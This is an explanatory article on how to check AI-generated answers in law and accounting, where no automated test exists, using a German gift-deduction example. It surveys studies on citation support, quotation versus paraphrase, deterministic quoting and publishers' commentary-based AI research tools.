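# Verifying AI Answers in Law and Accounting, Where No Automated Test Exists

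## What it takes to check an answer when no test exists

Lawyers and accountants now put many of their questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and someone has to check the answers. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in 2025 and organization-wide use reached roughly 40% in 2026. One public database of court matters involving material invented by AI, such as nonexistent cases, has more than 2,290 entries. Programmers, who use the same kind of AI to write code, can check it by running tests, but lawyers and accountants mostly have no such tests.

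### Tests and oracles

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of another program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so the function should return "false" for 1900. Software engineers call the source of the expected result the oracle. Here the oracle is an undisputed rule, and the test takes a fraction of a second and can run again after every change to the code.

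For most real programs, nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. This is the oracle problem, and it means that checking code differs from checking law only in degree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls one true oracle for a piece of software "an unreasonable assumption", because engineers may disagree about what counts as correct behavior. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote oracles or acted as oracles themselves, and in just over half of them the verdict rested on no specification. They suggest asking what one would point to in defending a verdict, a question familiar to lawyers.

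Tax software falls between work that automated tests can check and work that they can't. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) had AI agents turn US tax publications into working code. The code runs like any other, but somebody has to interpret the statute to determine what a given person owes.

### A 45-euro gift

Suppose a German company buys a client a bottle of champagne for 45 euros and wants to know whether it may deduct the cost from its taxable profit. Under section 4(5), first sentence, no. 1 of the Income Tax Act, a company may deduct gifts to someone who is not its employee only if everything it gave that person in the financial year cost no more than a fixed limit in total. An act of 27 March 2024 raised the limit from 35 to 50 euros with effect from 1 January 2024, according to a letter from the finance ministry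 to the tax authorities (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, *Anhebung der Freigrenze für Geschenke von 35 € auf 50 €*, 2024). The limit was still 50 euros in April 2026, according to an accounting firm's client note (Rath, Anders, Dr. Wanner & Partner, *Geschenken an Geschäftsfreunde*, 2026). Since 45 is less than 50, the company may deduct the cost.

That looks a lot like the leap-year function, and one could write it as a single line of code, but the question omits two facts the code would need. The first is what else the client received that year. In another note, Rath, Anders, Dr. Wanner & Partner use the same bottle as an example, then add a 20-euro bottle of wine for the same client at Christmas. This brings the year's total to 65 euros, and the company loses the whole deduction, including the champagne. The second is whether the company can reclaim value-added tax (VAT) on its purchases.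 The accounting-software cooperative DATEV explains that a company that can reclaim VAT measures the gift without it, while one that cannot has to include it. With 19% VAT the champagne costs 53.55 euros, so the answer is no for a company that cannot reclaim VAT.

Germany's highest tax court and the tax offices also disagree about what counts towards the 50-euro limit. A company may pay the client's income tax on a gift, at a flat rate of 30%, so that the client owes no tax on it. The court, the Bundesfinanzhof, counted that tax towards the limit in *Pauschale Einkommensteuer auf Geschenke unterliegt Abzugsverbot* (2017). The tax offices count only the gift, according to Spahn's webinar *Steuerliche Möglichkeiten mit Gutscheinen, Aufmerksamkeiten & Geschenken* (2023), and Happe describes the same practice under the 50-euro limit. The flat tax on the champagne is at least 13.50 euros, so anyone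 writing an answer key would have to choose between the court's total of at least 58.50 euros and the tax offices' total of 45.

Mistakes also surface late. The company in the court's case organized concerts and gave away free tickets. In 2012 it paid 26,760 euros in flat tax and surcharges on tickets from 2007 to 2010, and it wanted to deduct that payment. The tax office refused in 2013, and the final ruling came in March 2017. The company waited five years to learn how to treat one payment, whereas a failing unit test shows up within seconds. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes working out the correct result for even one taxpayer as slow, expensive and error-prone, partly because so much of it is a matter of judgment.

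### What a legal claim has to satisfy

In place of an oracle, lawyers and accountants have a ranked set of authorities, which are sources that can justify a conclusion. For the gift, the statute comes first. Judgments interpret it, and in countries such as the United States a higher court's judgment also binds the courts below. Official guidance, such as a finance ministry letter, binds the tax offices but not the courts. Commentary, an expert's published section-by-section explanation of a law, isn't binding but can be persuasive. In the ticket case, the Bundesfinanzhof cited many commentaries for its view that the flat tax is a further gift. It also listed commentators who disagreed, and rejected their view because of the statute's wording and purpose. German practitioners still rely on commentaries, which is why there are AI research tools built on German tax and law commentaries. In accounting,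 a standard often takes the place of the statute.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to check how an answer uses legal authority. A claim has what they call legal warrant if its source meets five conditions together: it exists, applies to the situation, is current for the date in question, has the status the answer gives it, and supports the proposition. These conditions depend on context, so the same sentence with the same citation may be right for one user and wrong for another. Their main example is a person who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A rule of procedure sets 30 days for ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph sets 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "30 days" that cites the rule would pass a check that the rule exists and is about appeal deadlines,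 but it would still be wrong.

An AI answer about the champagne can fail any of the five conditions. It might rely on a judgment that no court handed down, which is the kind of failure newspapers report. It might also rely on the wrong 50-euro rule. Section 8(2) of the same Act contains another one, which the publisher Haufe applies to gifts for employees, and a client is not an employee. That answer comes out as "yes", so a reviewer who checks only the result will accept it.

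Failures of support are harder to notice. The 50-euro limit on gifts is all-or-nothing, so a company can deduct nothing for a 60-euro gift. A blog post by Giftcampaign, which sells promotional gifts, describes the limit as an allowance, which would let the company deduct 50 euros. An AI that repeated this claim and cited section 4(5) would be misrepresenting its source, because the section is real, current, binding and applicable but does not support the claim. If the AI cited the blog post as law, the failure would be one of status. Presenting the tax offices' way of counting the flat tax as settled law would also be a failure of status. That mistake is easier to make, because tax offices do use that method and most companies will never have reason to question it.

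A quotation can be perfectly accurate and still fail the condition of being current. In its 2017 judgment, the Bundesfinanzhof restated the gift rule as it stood in 2012, with the 35-euro limit. A verbatim answer, one made of word-for-word passages from a source, could copy that paragraph, name the court and the date, and wrongly conclude that 45 euros is too much for a gift made now. Comparing the quotation with the judgment would not reveal the error. Other sources also contain the old limit. A research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, gave it in 2018, when it was still correct. A tax guide for sports clubs from LSB Bremen, a regional sports federation, still gave it in a copy printed on 12 June 2026. A checker can't simply discard the old text, because it is correct for a gift made in December 2023.

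Taranukhin and Shwartz label each claim by how it relates to its sources, rather than just passing or failing it. A source may support a claim directly or by inference, support only part of it, contradict it, not address it, or be out of scope. Where valid sources conflict, the label is "unsettled". The flat-tax question would get that label, and an AI that reported the conflict would earn credit. To test whether the labels were usable, they wrote 18 short answers to six legal questions themselves, including one plain, confident answer to each. None of the 18 named an invented source, but five of the six confident answers lacked warrant. The questions were built to produce such failures, so the trial doesn't show how often real systems fail. Their time estimates may be more useful. Picking out the claims and linking them to sources would take 10 to 20 minutes per question, and the difficult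 ones would need another 20 to 40 minutes of legal review.

Many of these failures are called hallucinations, which loosely means AI output that is false or that credits a source with something it does not contain. Researchers define the term differently, so one study's hallucination rate may not be comparable with another's. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents and the language model then writes its answer from them. Taranukhin and Shwartz note that this reduces wrong and badly sourced answers but does not eliminate them. It also gives the user documents to read. But a system that fetches the 2017 judgment and misses the 2024 amendment will wrongly tell the company that it cannot deduct the champagne, even though it cites the judgment accurately.

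### What is missing from the answer

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. Errors of commission appear in the output, where a reader can look them up. They include invented cases, garbled quotations and misstated holdings. An error of omission leaves out something the output should include, such as a controlling judgment or a material fact. Williams reports that one New York judge considers it a major problem when AI-generated filings ignore controlling appellate decisions.

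An answer to the company might read: "Yes. Under section 4(5) no. 1 of the Income Tax Act the limit is 50 euros, and the gift cost 45." Every statement in it is true, but it omits the yearly total and the 2017 judgment on the flat tax. A careful reader who opens the statute may notice the yearly total, because it is in the same sentence as the limit. Nothing in the answer or the statute would lead the reader to the judgment. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, and that reviewing the output cannot reveal one "even in principle".

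Williams's claim is slightly too strong, because a tax adviser who already knows the 2017 judgment will see at once that it is missing. But that knowledge doesn't come from the answer, and it helps only with gaps the adviser could have filled unaided. For everyone else Williams seems right, so the more a checker worries about omissions, the less time the AI saves.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is to compare the answer with a source, as when the company's accountant opens section 4(5) and reads it against the AI's answer. This catches invented authorities and most misrepresented ones. It also catches outdated ones if the accountant opens the current statute rather than the document the AI cited. How long the check takes may depend on whether the answer quotes its source or rephrases it.

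An expert can do more, and might ask about the Christmas wine before answering. But experts cost money, and they disagree, as the commentators did over the flat tax. They also get used to answers that look fine. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers do this in practice.

Software can look up every citation in a database within seconds. To judge whether a source supports a claim, developers often use a second language model, called an LLM judge. Mughal and Bilal point out that this label describes how a verdict is produced but not what it is based on. The judge may be comparing the answer with the current statute, or it may be relying on its training data, where the 35-euro limit appeared for many years before the current one.

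The last kind of check tests whether figures agree with one another, and it needs no authority. Bookkeepers do this when they reconcile a ledger with a bank statement. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues do it by comparing pairs of taxpayers. If two people differ only in that one of them is blind, the blind person should not owe more, whatever the exact amounts. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* reports that such comparisons revealed that an open-source tax program had not incorporated new legislation correctly.

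Consistency checks can miss errors, though. In an example from Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues, a single US taxpayer pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next band, so the tax on $20,000 is $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything gives $2,400, but it still passes the test that tax should never fall as income rises. To catch the fault, they compare how fast the tax rises at several incomes, because the rate should increase at $11,600 and in the faulty program it doesn't. But somebody must first find the $11,600 threshold in the tax rules, so the better test is already partly a check against a source. Consistency checks can't settle how to record the champagne. One bookkeeper may enter it as a deductible expense and another as a non-deductible gift, and both sets of books will match the bank statement to the cent.

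## Quoted or rephrased answers: a Stanford experiment on checking time

An answer's wording affects how long it takes to check against its sources, even when the facts are the same. For *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), three computer scientists at Stanford University, paid people to check answers that ranged from pure quotation to free rewriting. The further a sentence's wording was from its source, the longer the raters took to check it. But the raters also found the rewritten answers more useful.

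The team had first surveyed 200 people about search engines and chatbots. For high-stakes questions, people who had used both preferred search engines, partly because they could see where the information came from. The experiment tested whether one system could show people where its information came from and still write a readable answer.

### Five kinds of answer

Worledge and colleagues place answers on a scale from search engines, which show extracts from their sources, to chatbots, which write their own text. They define five kinds of answer along this scale by the logical relation between a sentence, u, and the passages it cites, Q. The relation Q ⇒ u means that u must be true if Q is true. Q ⇔ u means that each follows from the other, so the sentence contains the same information as the passages.

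Suppose a tax guide states the German gift rule this way: "Gifts to a client are deductible only if they cost no more than 50 euros in total in the financial year." Each answer below links to the guide.

| Kind of answer | Relation to the source | The gift rule in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is the passage itself | The guide's paragraph on gifts, displayed like a search result |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, with the source's words in quotation marks | According to the guide, "gifts to a client are deductible only if they cost no more than 50 euros in total in the financial year". |
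| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u, in new words | If a client's gifts for the financial year add up to more than 50 euros, the giver cannot deduct them. |
| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | Gifts worth 65 euros to one client in one financial year are not deductible. |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ only the cited part of u | Gifts worth 65 euros to one client in one financial year are not deductible, and before 2024 the limit was 35 euros. |

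The entailed sentence contains less than the guide, since nobody could work out the 50-euro limit from it. The abstractive sentence adds a last clause that is true but isn't in the guide, so a reader who follows the link to check it won't find it there. Extractive and quoted answers are both verbatim, and the other three kinds are rephrased.

### The experiment

To make the comparison fair, the team based all five kinds of answer on the same quotations. For two of the four sets of questions, they searched Google, cut the text of the top 50 results into snippets of about 1,000 characters and kept the ten most relevant. The other two sets came with their own sources. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote ten answers to each question using word-for-word quotations from the snippets, and the team kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. Quotations made up 82% of the words in these quoted answers and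 averaged 14.5 words each. GPT-4 then rewrote each quoted answer as a paraphrase, a more concise entailed answer and an abstractive answer with added information.

The experiment also included two other systems, for a total of seven. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and a Google tool called Vertex then searched for supporting passages. The other was Gemini, Google's public chatbot, as it worked in August and September 2024 with its "double-check response" feature switched on.

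The 480 questions came from four sets. One consisted of real Google searches, and another of similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader. Questions in the third set required facts from several sources, such as who someone's paternal grandfather was. The fourth contained medical questions from consumers. No set was devoted to legal or tax questions.

The raters were 31 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They lived in the United States, had passed a trial task and earned $16 an hour. They rated each whole answer for fluency and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 3. Then they decided, for each sentence, whether the cited sources together supported everything in it. Worledge and colleagues call the share of fully supported sentences "citation coverage". The team timed each decision and, because some people read faster than others,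 divided each time by the same rater's average for quoted sentences. No rater checked citations in two versions of an answer to the same question.

### What the raters found

According to the abstract, as answers become more abstractive, usefulness rises by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences falls by as much as 50%, and checking takes up to three times as long. The results section gives the first two figures as "over 200%" and "over 50%", both from comparing search-style extracts with the GPT-4 answers that had citations added afterwards. The threefold checking time comes from comparing the same GPT-4 answers with quoted ones. An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, even from the worst possible rating to the best, so perhaps the usefulness figure means that the average more than doubled.

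Those extremes differ in more than their wording, as the team's counts show:

| System | Sentences without full support | Average length of answer | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 10% | 57 words | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 11% | 60 words | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 15% | 33 words | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 24% | 38 words | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 57% | 34 words | 3.14 |
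| Gemini | 83% | 48 words | 1.00 |

Rewording quotations reduced their support only slightly. Support was much lower in the two systems that added some or all of their citations after writing. Of the sentences that needed a source, only 43.4% were fully supported in the GPT-4 answers with later citations, and only 15.0% in Gemini's. Most of Gemini's failures were sentences with no citation, and many of those may have been true. Checking took three times as long at least partly because raters had to look at about three citations per sentence instead of one.

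Comparing quoted and paraphrased answers is the fairest way to measure how much rewording slows checking, because they contain the same information at nearly the same length, with almost as many citations per sentence. Raters needed over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. Checking times also rose along the scale when the team counted only fully supported sentences, so bad citations did not account for all the extra time.

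These times are for single sentences, though, and quoted answers are much longer than entailed or abstractive ones. When the team timed whole answers, quoted ones still took about as long to check as the others, or less. The whole-answer results are noisier, but they suggest that quotation has a smaller advantage for someone who intends to check everything.

Unsupported sentences were also usually easier to spot in quoted answers, where 68% of them had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, 67% of the failures had a citation that supported only part of the sentence. A reader has to open the source and check each claim to find those.

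An earlier experiment at Google had similar results. In *SEMQA*, Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) studied semi-extractive answers, in which a model copies factual statements word for word from several sources and joins them with a few words of its own. They had people write 4,009 such answers to 1,376 questions as training and test material. They then had the same Google model answer questions in this style and in free prose with citations, and asked raters to score the answers. Raters worked more than twice as fast per word on the semi-extractive answers, and judged them more correct and slightly less fluent. The semi-extractive answers were generally longer, so raters saved proportionally less time per answer than per word.

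Schuster and colleagues also explain why quotation should help. To check a paraphrase, a reader has to split it into separate claims, find each one in the source and compare the wordings, whereas with a quotation the reader mostly has to make sure it fits its context.

### Lay raters and professional readers

Worledge and colleagues recommend extractive or quoted answers for lawyers who are searching for and reading legal documents, as long as the lawyers make the legal arguments themselves. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it. Their raters were not lawyers and judged whether short web extracts supported general-knowledge sentences.

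Professionals, too, would probably check quoted answers faster than rephrased ones, because comparing two wordings takes effort for anyone. It might take a lawyer even more effort, since the difference between "may" and "must" matters in law. But a tax adviser who knows section 4(5) of the Income Tax Act can spot a bad paraphrase of it without looking it up. Lawyers also have to read the text around a quotation, which takes time even when the quotation is exact. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much time a law firm would save.

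The experiment's conditions also favored quotation. Raters were told in the instructions that they could trust every quotation to match its source word for word, and the screen highlighted the cited passage. A lawyer who gets a quotation from an ordinary chatbot has no such assurance and must first check that the words appear in the source.

The team also did not measure whether quotations help people notice wrong answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, came closer to measuring this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They had 162 members of the public judge AI answers about three articles on threatened animals, and deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an explanation written by a second AI.

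| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Correct judgments | AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so the paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time with no clear loss of accuracy. The AI explanations saved even more time, but people who read them accepted far too many answers and caught significantly fewer of the wrong ones. When answers summarized or listed several things, people were most accurate with the full article, although its lead over the three paragraphs was not significant. Irons and colleagues caution that professionals who care about the data might accept fewer bad explanations.

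Faster checking can also leave people bad at catching errors. In *HoT* (2025), users worked nearly 25% faster when highlights linked facts in the question to the AI's reasoning. But they noticed only about 55% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used an interface that matched each claim in an AI answer with evidence from the papers. They trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they didn't edit its text any differently. The developers blame time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface.

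### Letting ordinary software insert the quotation

The Stanford raters could trust the quotations because the team had matched them to the sources by computer. There is a stricter method, in which the language model never gets to write the quotation. Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, described it in 2024 for Invetech, a company that designs medical devices. "Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same output, as in an ordinary database and unlike in most uses of a language model. The basic version works like this:

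1. Software cuts the documents into pieces about a paragraph long and gives each piece a unique identifier, for example "Income Tax Act, section 4(5), no. 1".
2. When a user asks a question, the system fetches the most relevant pieces and passes them to the language model together with their identifiers.
3. The model writes a short answer and puts an identifier wherever a quotation belongs.
4. Ordinary software discards any quotation the model has written out, looks up the identifier in the database and inserts the stored text.
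5. If the database has no such identifier, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

The inserted text has a blue background, and the model's own text has a white one. The model can still pick the wrong paragraph, and its own sentences can still be false, but it can't change the inserted text.

Yeung tested the method on 60 questions and compared it with a standard RAG system that used ChatGPT 4. The blue boxes contained no hallucinations, as the design guarantees. Outside them, the hallucination rate fell from 12% to 2%. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88%. With 60 questions, these last two gains amount to about one question and three questions, respectively. Yeung doesn't define a hallucination, did not publish the questions and calls the results preliminary. The results are evidence of little more than that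 the method did no harm in one early trial.

Many systems use a simpler method, in which the model writes out a quotation and software searches the source for the same string. This detects altered words after the model has written them, whereas deterministic quoting prevents them. One advantage of string matching is that the model can quote half a sentence, while Yeung's basic version always displays whole paragraphs. But someone has to decide what counts as a match. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tolerate differences in capitalization and minor symbols, and allow an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. That seems sensible for the medical guidelines they studied, but in a statute an ellipsis could omit the exception that decides the case.

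The stricter method adds more when models misquote often, but the best ones now rarely do. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools 102 research articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Each tool had to fill in a table with one supporting quotation per article. All 100 quotations from OpenAI's Codex and all 101 from Anthropic's Claude Code matched the articles word for word. Google's NotebookLM quoted 94 of 101 exactly and changed the wording of the other seven without marking the changes. It also gave the wrong page for 52 of the 94 exact quotations, which slows down a human checker.

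Smaller models are worse at quoting exactly. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models to support their answers to 222 medical questions with exact quotations, and only 69.0% of the quotations from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the check. A database lookup is therefore still useful for smaller models.

### What an exact quotation leaves open

An exact quotation guarantees that its words are in the source, or at least in the copy the system has stored. Of the five conditions Taranukhin and Shwartz set for legal warrant, it establishes only that the source exists. The quoted rule may still be out of date, lack the status the answer gives it, not apply to the client, or not support the conclusion.

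The most familiar problem is quoting out of context. Of the 1,383 citations in quoted answers, Worledge and colleagues found only three that failed to support any part of their sentence, and in all three the quotation was out of context. One answer about Indian constitutional law quoted a web page as saying that the right to property is a legal right but not a fundamental one. On the page, that sentence was part of a multiple-choice question, one of several statements for students to judge true or false. The raters' training material had another example: "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". In the source, "these uses" were things like glass, grease and batteries, but the AI's answer put the quotation straight after a sentence about extracting lithium by electrolysis, so it seemed to be about that.

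A tool can also quote real words but misidentify the kind of document they come from. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had the three tools write a review of the Spanish plume articles, NotebookLM used two direct quotations and got both citations wrong. It credited one sentence to a published article, but the words came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. The legal equivalent would be to quote a party's argument as the court's ruling. Searching for the quoted words in a folder with both documents would find an exact match despite the wrong attribution.

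Whether quotations are current depends on the database. Yeung mentions that a collection may contain several revisions of one document, which makes it harder to give each piece a unique identifier. If the database contains one version of the Income Tax Act with the 35-euro limit and another with the 50-euro limit, the software will insert whichever version the model picks and display it on the same blue background that reassures readers.

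The largest gap in recent tests is between how often AI claims come with a quotation and how often the quotation supports the claim. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did best, with 78.3% of its claims fully supported. An LLM judge assessed the support, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70.

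Most of the unsupported claims went a little further than their quotations. One answer advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant woman "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. Less often, a claim turned a mild recommendation into a strong one or extended it to a wider group of patients. Such changes would matter just as much in a legal answer.

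The missing evidence was usually in the same guideline sections. When the researchers had a model search those sections for further quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%. So the model had mostly read the right material but quoted too little of it. Telling models that their quotations must support every point of a claim helped most of them, but did not fully solve the problem. The conditions were also easy, because the researchers had an AI model write the questions from the guidelines, which therefore contained the answers.

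### Answers made only of quotations

KR Labs' open-source system *Verbatim RAG* tries to avoid unsupported claims by not letting the model make claims of its own. It fetches documents like any RAG system, then marks the passages relevant to the question and places them in a template with links to the sources. The developers say this prevents hallucination.

The hard part is then choosing the passages. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the system to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. To test it, they retrieved five pieces of text for each of 20 queries and marked by hand the words that answered the query. The best program, a small model trained for this task, found 45% of the marked text, and 65% of what it chose was marked. The best large language model found more (54%), but only 45% of what it chose was marked.

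The test is small, and the annotators were not experts in every topic. They describe the choice of passages as partly subjective, so some of the program's apparent errors may be reasonable choices. The paper's subtitle promises "hallucination-free question answering", but its introduction counts irrelevant output as hallucination, and by that definition the system isn't hallucination-free. A lawyer would worry more about the half it left out, since the missing passage could be the exception to the rule. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other systems, which were better at citing the right document than at finding the exact passage in it.

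### Rephrased answers with links

Most people who ask a commercial AI a question get a rephrased answer with links. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers asked each model 11,200 real questions from online forums, on subjects including law and personal finance, and downloaded the cited pages where they could. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% did not reflect what the source said, and 27.1% led to a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. An LLM graded the citations, after tests in which it mostly agreed with human annotators.

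The models that represented their sources most faithfully often did not choose the best sources. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources in 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Quotation would help with misrepresentation but not with unsuitable sources. A perfect quotation from Giftcampaign's blog post would still give the wrong rule about the 50-euro limit.

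Errors can also arise between the source and the answer. In "deep research" systems, one AI agent reads documents and takes notes, and another turns the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a case in which the first agent took figures from several documents but cited only an OECD report on pension funds, which did not support them. The second agent copied both the figures and the citation, so comparing the final report with the notes would not have revealed the error.

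*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model used to write the claim. A model may produce an answer from its training data and then attach a document that happens to confirm it. This hardly matters to a lawyer who has read the document, since the document justifies the claim either way, but it matters for the next question because a model that relies on its training data may miss a change in the law.

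### The case for rephrasing

Despite its advantages, quotation is often not enough to answer a client's question in law or accounting, because clients rarely ask what a source says and instead want to know how it applies to them.

One question in the Stanford experiment was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four accurate quotations about the films and their directors but did not include a yes or no. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave the directors' nationalities, one Argentine and the other British. Raters found some quoted answers to multi-source questions like this one less than fully useful, and about half of those gave the premises without the conclusion. Paraphrasing doesn't fix this, because a paraphrase may not add or remove anything. On these questions, raters found paraphrased answers no more useful than quoted ones, but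 they found entailed answers more useful.

Legal advice needs this last step even more, because it depends partly on facts that no published source contains. For example, "Your company cannot deduct the champagne" follows from the Income Tax Act only in combination with the fact that the company also gave the client a 20-euro bottle of wine. By Worledge and colleagues' definitions, the sentence is abstractive unless the system can cite the company's own records as well as the law. A system that may only quote legal texts has to leave this step to the reader, which suits a tax adviser, who is paid to do it, better than a shopkeeper.

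Rephrasing also makes answers shorter and easier to read. The quoted answer to a question about checking blood sugar had nine quotations, while the entailed version had four sentences. For the third-grader questions, the sources used words like "bicameral" and "synodical", which quoting would not have explained. Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend paraphrased or entailed answers for explaining legal documents to laypeople, but add that an expert still has to check them.

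Strict rules against unsupported statements can also make answers less insightful. Al Kalbani and colleagues told their three tools to give a source and page for every claim and never to go beyond the articles. Two experts then rated the reviews without knowing which tool had written which. One of them, a storm researcher, gave all three between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy but only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. The other gave higher scores, especially to Claude. The researchers partly blamed their own instructions, which penalized every unsupported statement and never rewarded a justified interpretation.

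The rules did not ensure good judgment either. When the tools had to classify articles by whether they discussed the Spanish plume in depth or only mentioned it, they wrongly classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Almost all of these errors came with a real quotation from the article. A lawyer faces a similar task when deciding whether a remark in a judgment was part of the court's reasoning or an aside.

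Worledge and colleagues suggest mixing the forms within one answer, as journalists do, by quoting the important parts and rephrasing the rest. For the gift, a system could insert from a database the sentence of section 4(5) that contains the limit, then add in its own words: "The champagne and the wine cost 65 euros together, so the company cannot deduct either." The reader wouldn't need to check the quotation word for word, but would still have to check that the stored version is current and that both bottles went to the same client in the same financial year.

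## AI research tools built on German tax and law commentaries

A German tax adviser with a question about a gift often opens a commentary before the statute. The publishers of these commentaries now sell AI tools that search them and write an answer. Most of the tools rephrase the commentaries, so the adviser reads an AI's explanation of an expert's explanation of the law.

### Why advisers trust commentaries

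A commentary explains what each phrase of a law means, how the courts have applied it and where opinions differ. One of the best known on income tax is *Einkommensteuergesetz* by Heinicke, Krüger and colleagues (42nd edition, 2023), which practitioners call "the Schmidt" after its founder, Ludwig Schmidt. Each author signs particular sections, so readers know whose opinion they are getting. Several of the authors have been judges at the Bundesfinanzhof.

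German lawyers depend on commentaries partly because a German judgment, with few exceptions, doesn't formally bind other courts in later cases. Instead of looking for one binding precedent, as a US lawyer can, a German lawyer has to work out what the courts and scholars think overall, and a good commentary already sets that out.

A citation to a commentary is also easy to check. The paragraphs are numbered in the margin, and the citation gives the author, work, edition, section and paragraph number, so a colleague or judge can find the passage in a minute. Courts cite commentaries the same way, as the Bundesfinanzhof did in the concert ticket case.

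The commentaries show who disagrees with whom by using "h.M." for the prevailing opinion and "a.A." for "of a different opinion". For example, after a statement that the flat tax counts towards the gift limit, "a.A." would introduce the people who think it doesn't.

The German tax profession treats commentaries almost as law. The *FAQ-Katalog* (2026) of the BStBK, the federal chamber of tax advisers, recommends checking AI output against "primary sources" such as statutes, guidelines and commentaries, although commentaries are, strictly speaking, secondary sources.

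A general chatbot can produce a plausible citation to a commentary without access to its text. Arconada Valbuena (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Kanzleialltag*, describes a lawyer who submitted a brief to a Cologne court with citations the judge considered invented. In July 2025 the judge told the lawyer not to do this again. Publishers can offer a remedy because they own the text of the commentaries.

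### Otto Schmidt Answers

Otto Schmidt, a legal publisher in Cologne, launched Answers on 1 December 2023, after about 180 firms and tax departments had tried a test version. It developed the tool with Taxy.io, a company that grew out of RWTH Aachen University. A licence costs 79 euros per person per month plus VAT, and the user also needs a subscription to one of the publisher's databases.

Answers is a RAG system that searches by meaning instead of by matching words, so a question about champagne for a client can lead to a paragraph about business gifts. It rephrases what it finds and links to the sources, which come only from its database of commentaries, handbooks, journals, statutes, official guidance and judgments. It can also draft letters and contracts, or compare an existing text with the sources.

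Otto Schmidt says in its FAQ that hallucinations, which it defines as invented assertions, are "excluded" because its database is vetted. But on whether users can cite the answers, it says that they bear the responsibility and should therefore check the text critically against the linked sources.

The publisher may mean only that Answers never makes up a source. That would be a useful guarantee, but the critical review could still find many other errors. An adviser who reads "excluded" will probably take it to mean that the answer is guaranteed to be true. BStBK is more careful and says that publishers' tools "largely" exclude hallucinations. Noxtua, which makes a rival tool with the publisher C.H.Beck, says only that the risk is "significantly reduced".

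A vetted database ensures that the model receives good text. It can't ensure that the model's own sentences are right, and there are several ways for them to go wrong:

- The search may return the wrong passage, such as one about the other 50-euro limit, which applies to employees.
- The model may change a term. German tax law distinguishes a *Freigrenze*, an all-or-nothing limit, from a *Freibetrag*, an allowance. An answer that swaps them repeats the mistake in Giftcampaign's blog post, but with a link to a commentary that has it right.
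- The model may overlook an "a.A." and present the view that an author rejects as the author's own.
- The model may fill a gap from its training data. Otto Schmidt contrasts Answers with ChatGPT, which it says repeats outdated training material, but a language model with training data of its own also writes the text in Answers.

Stanford researchers have found errors in US research tools of similar design. For Answers, the publisher gives no error rate.

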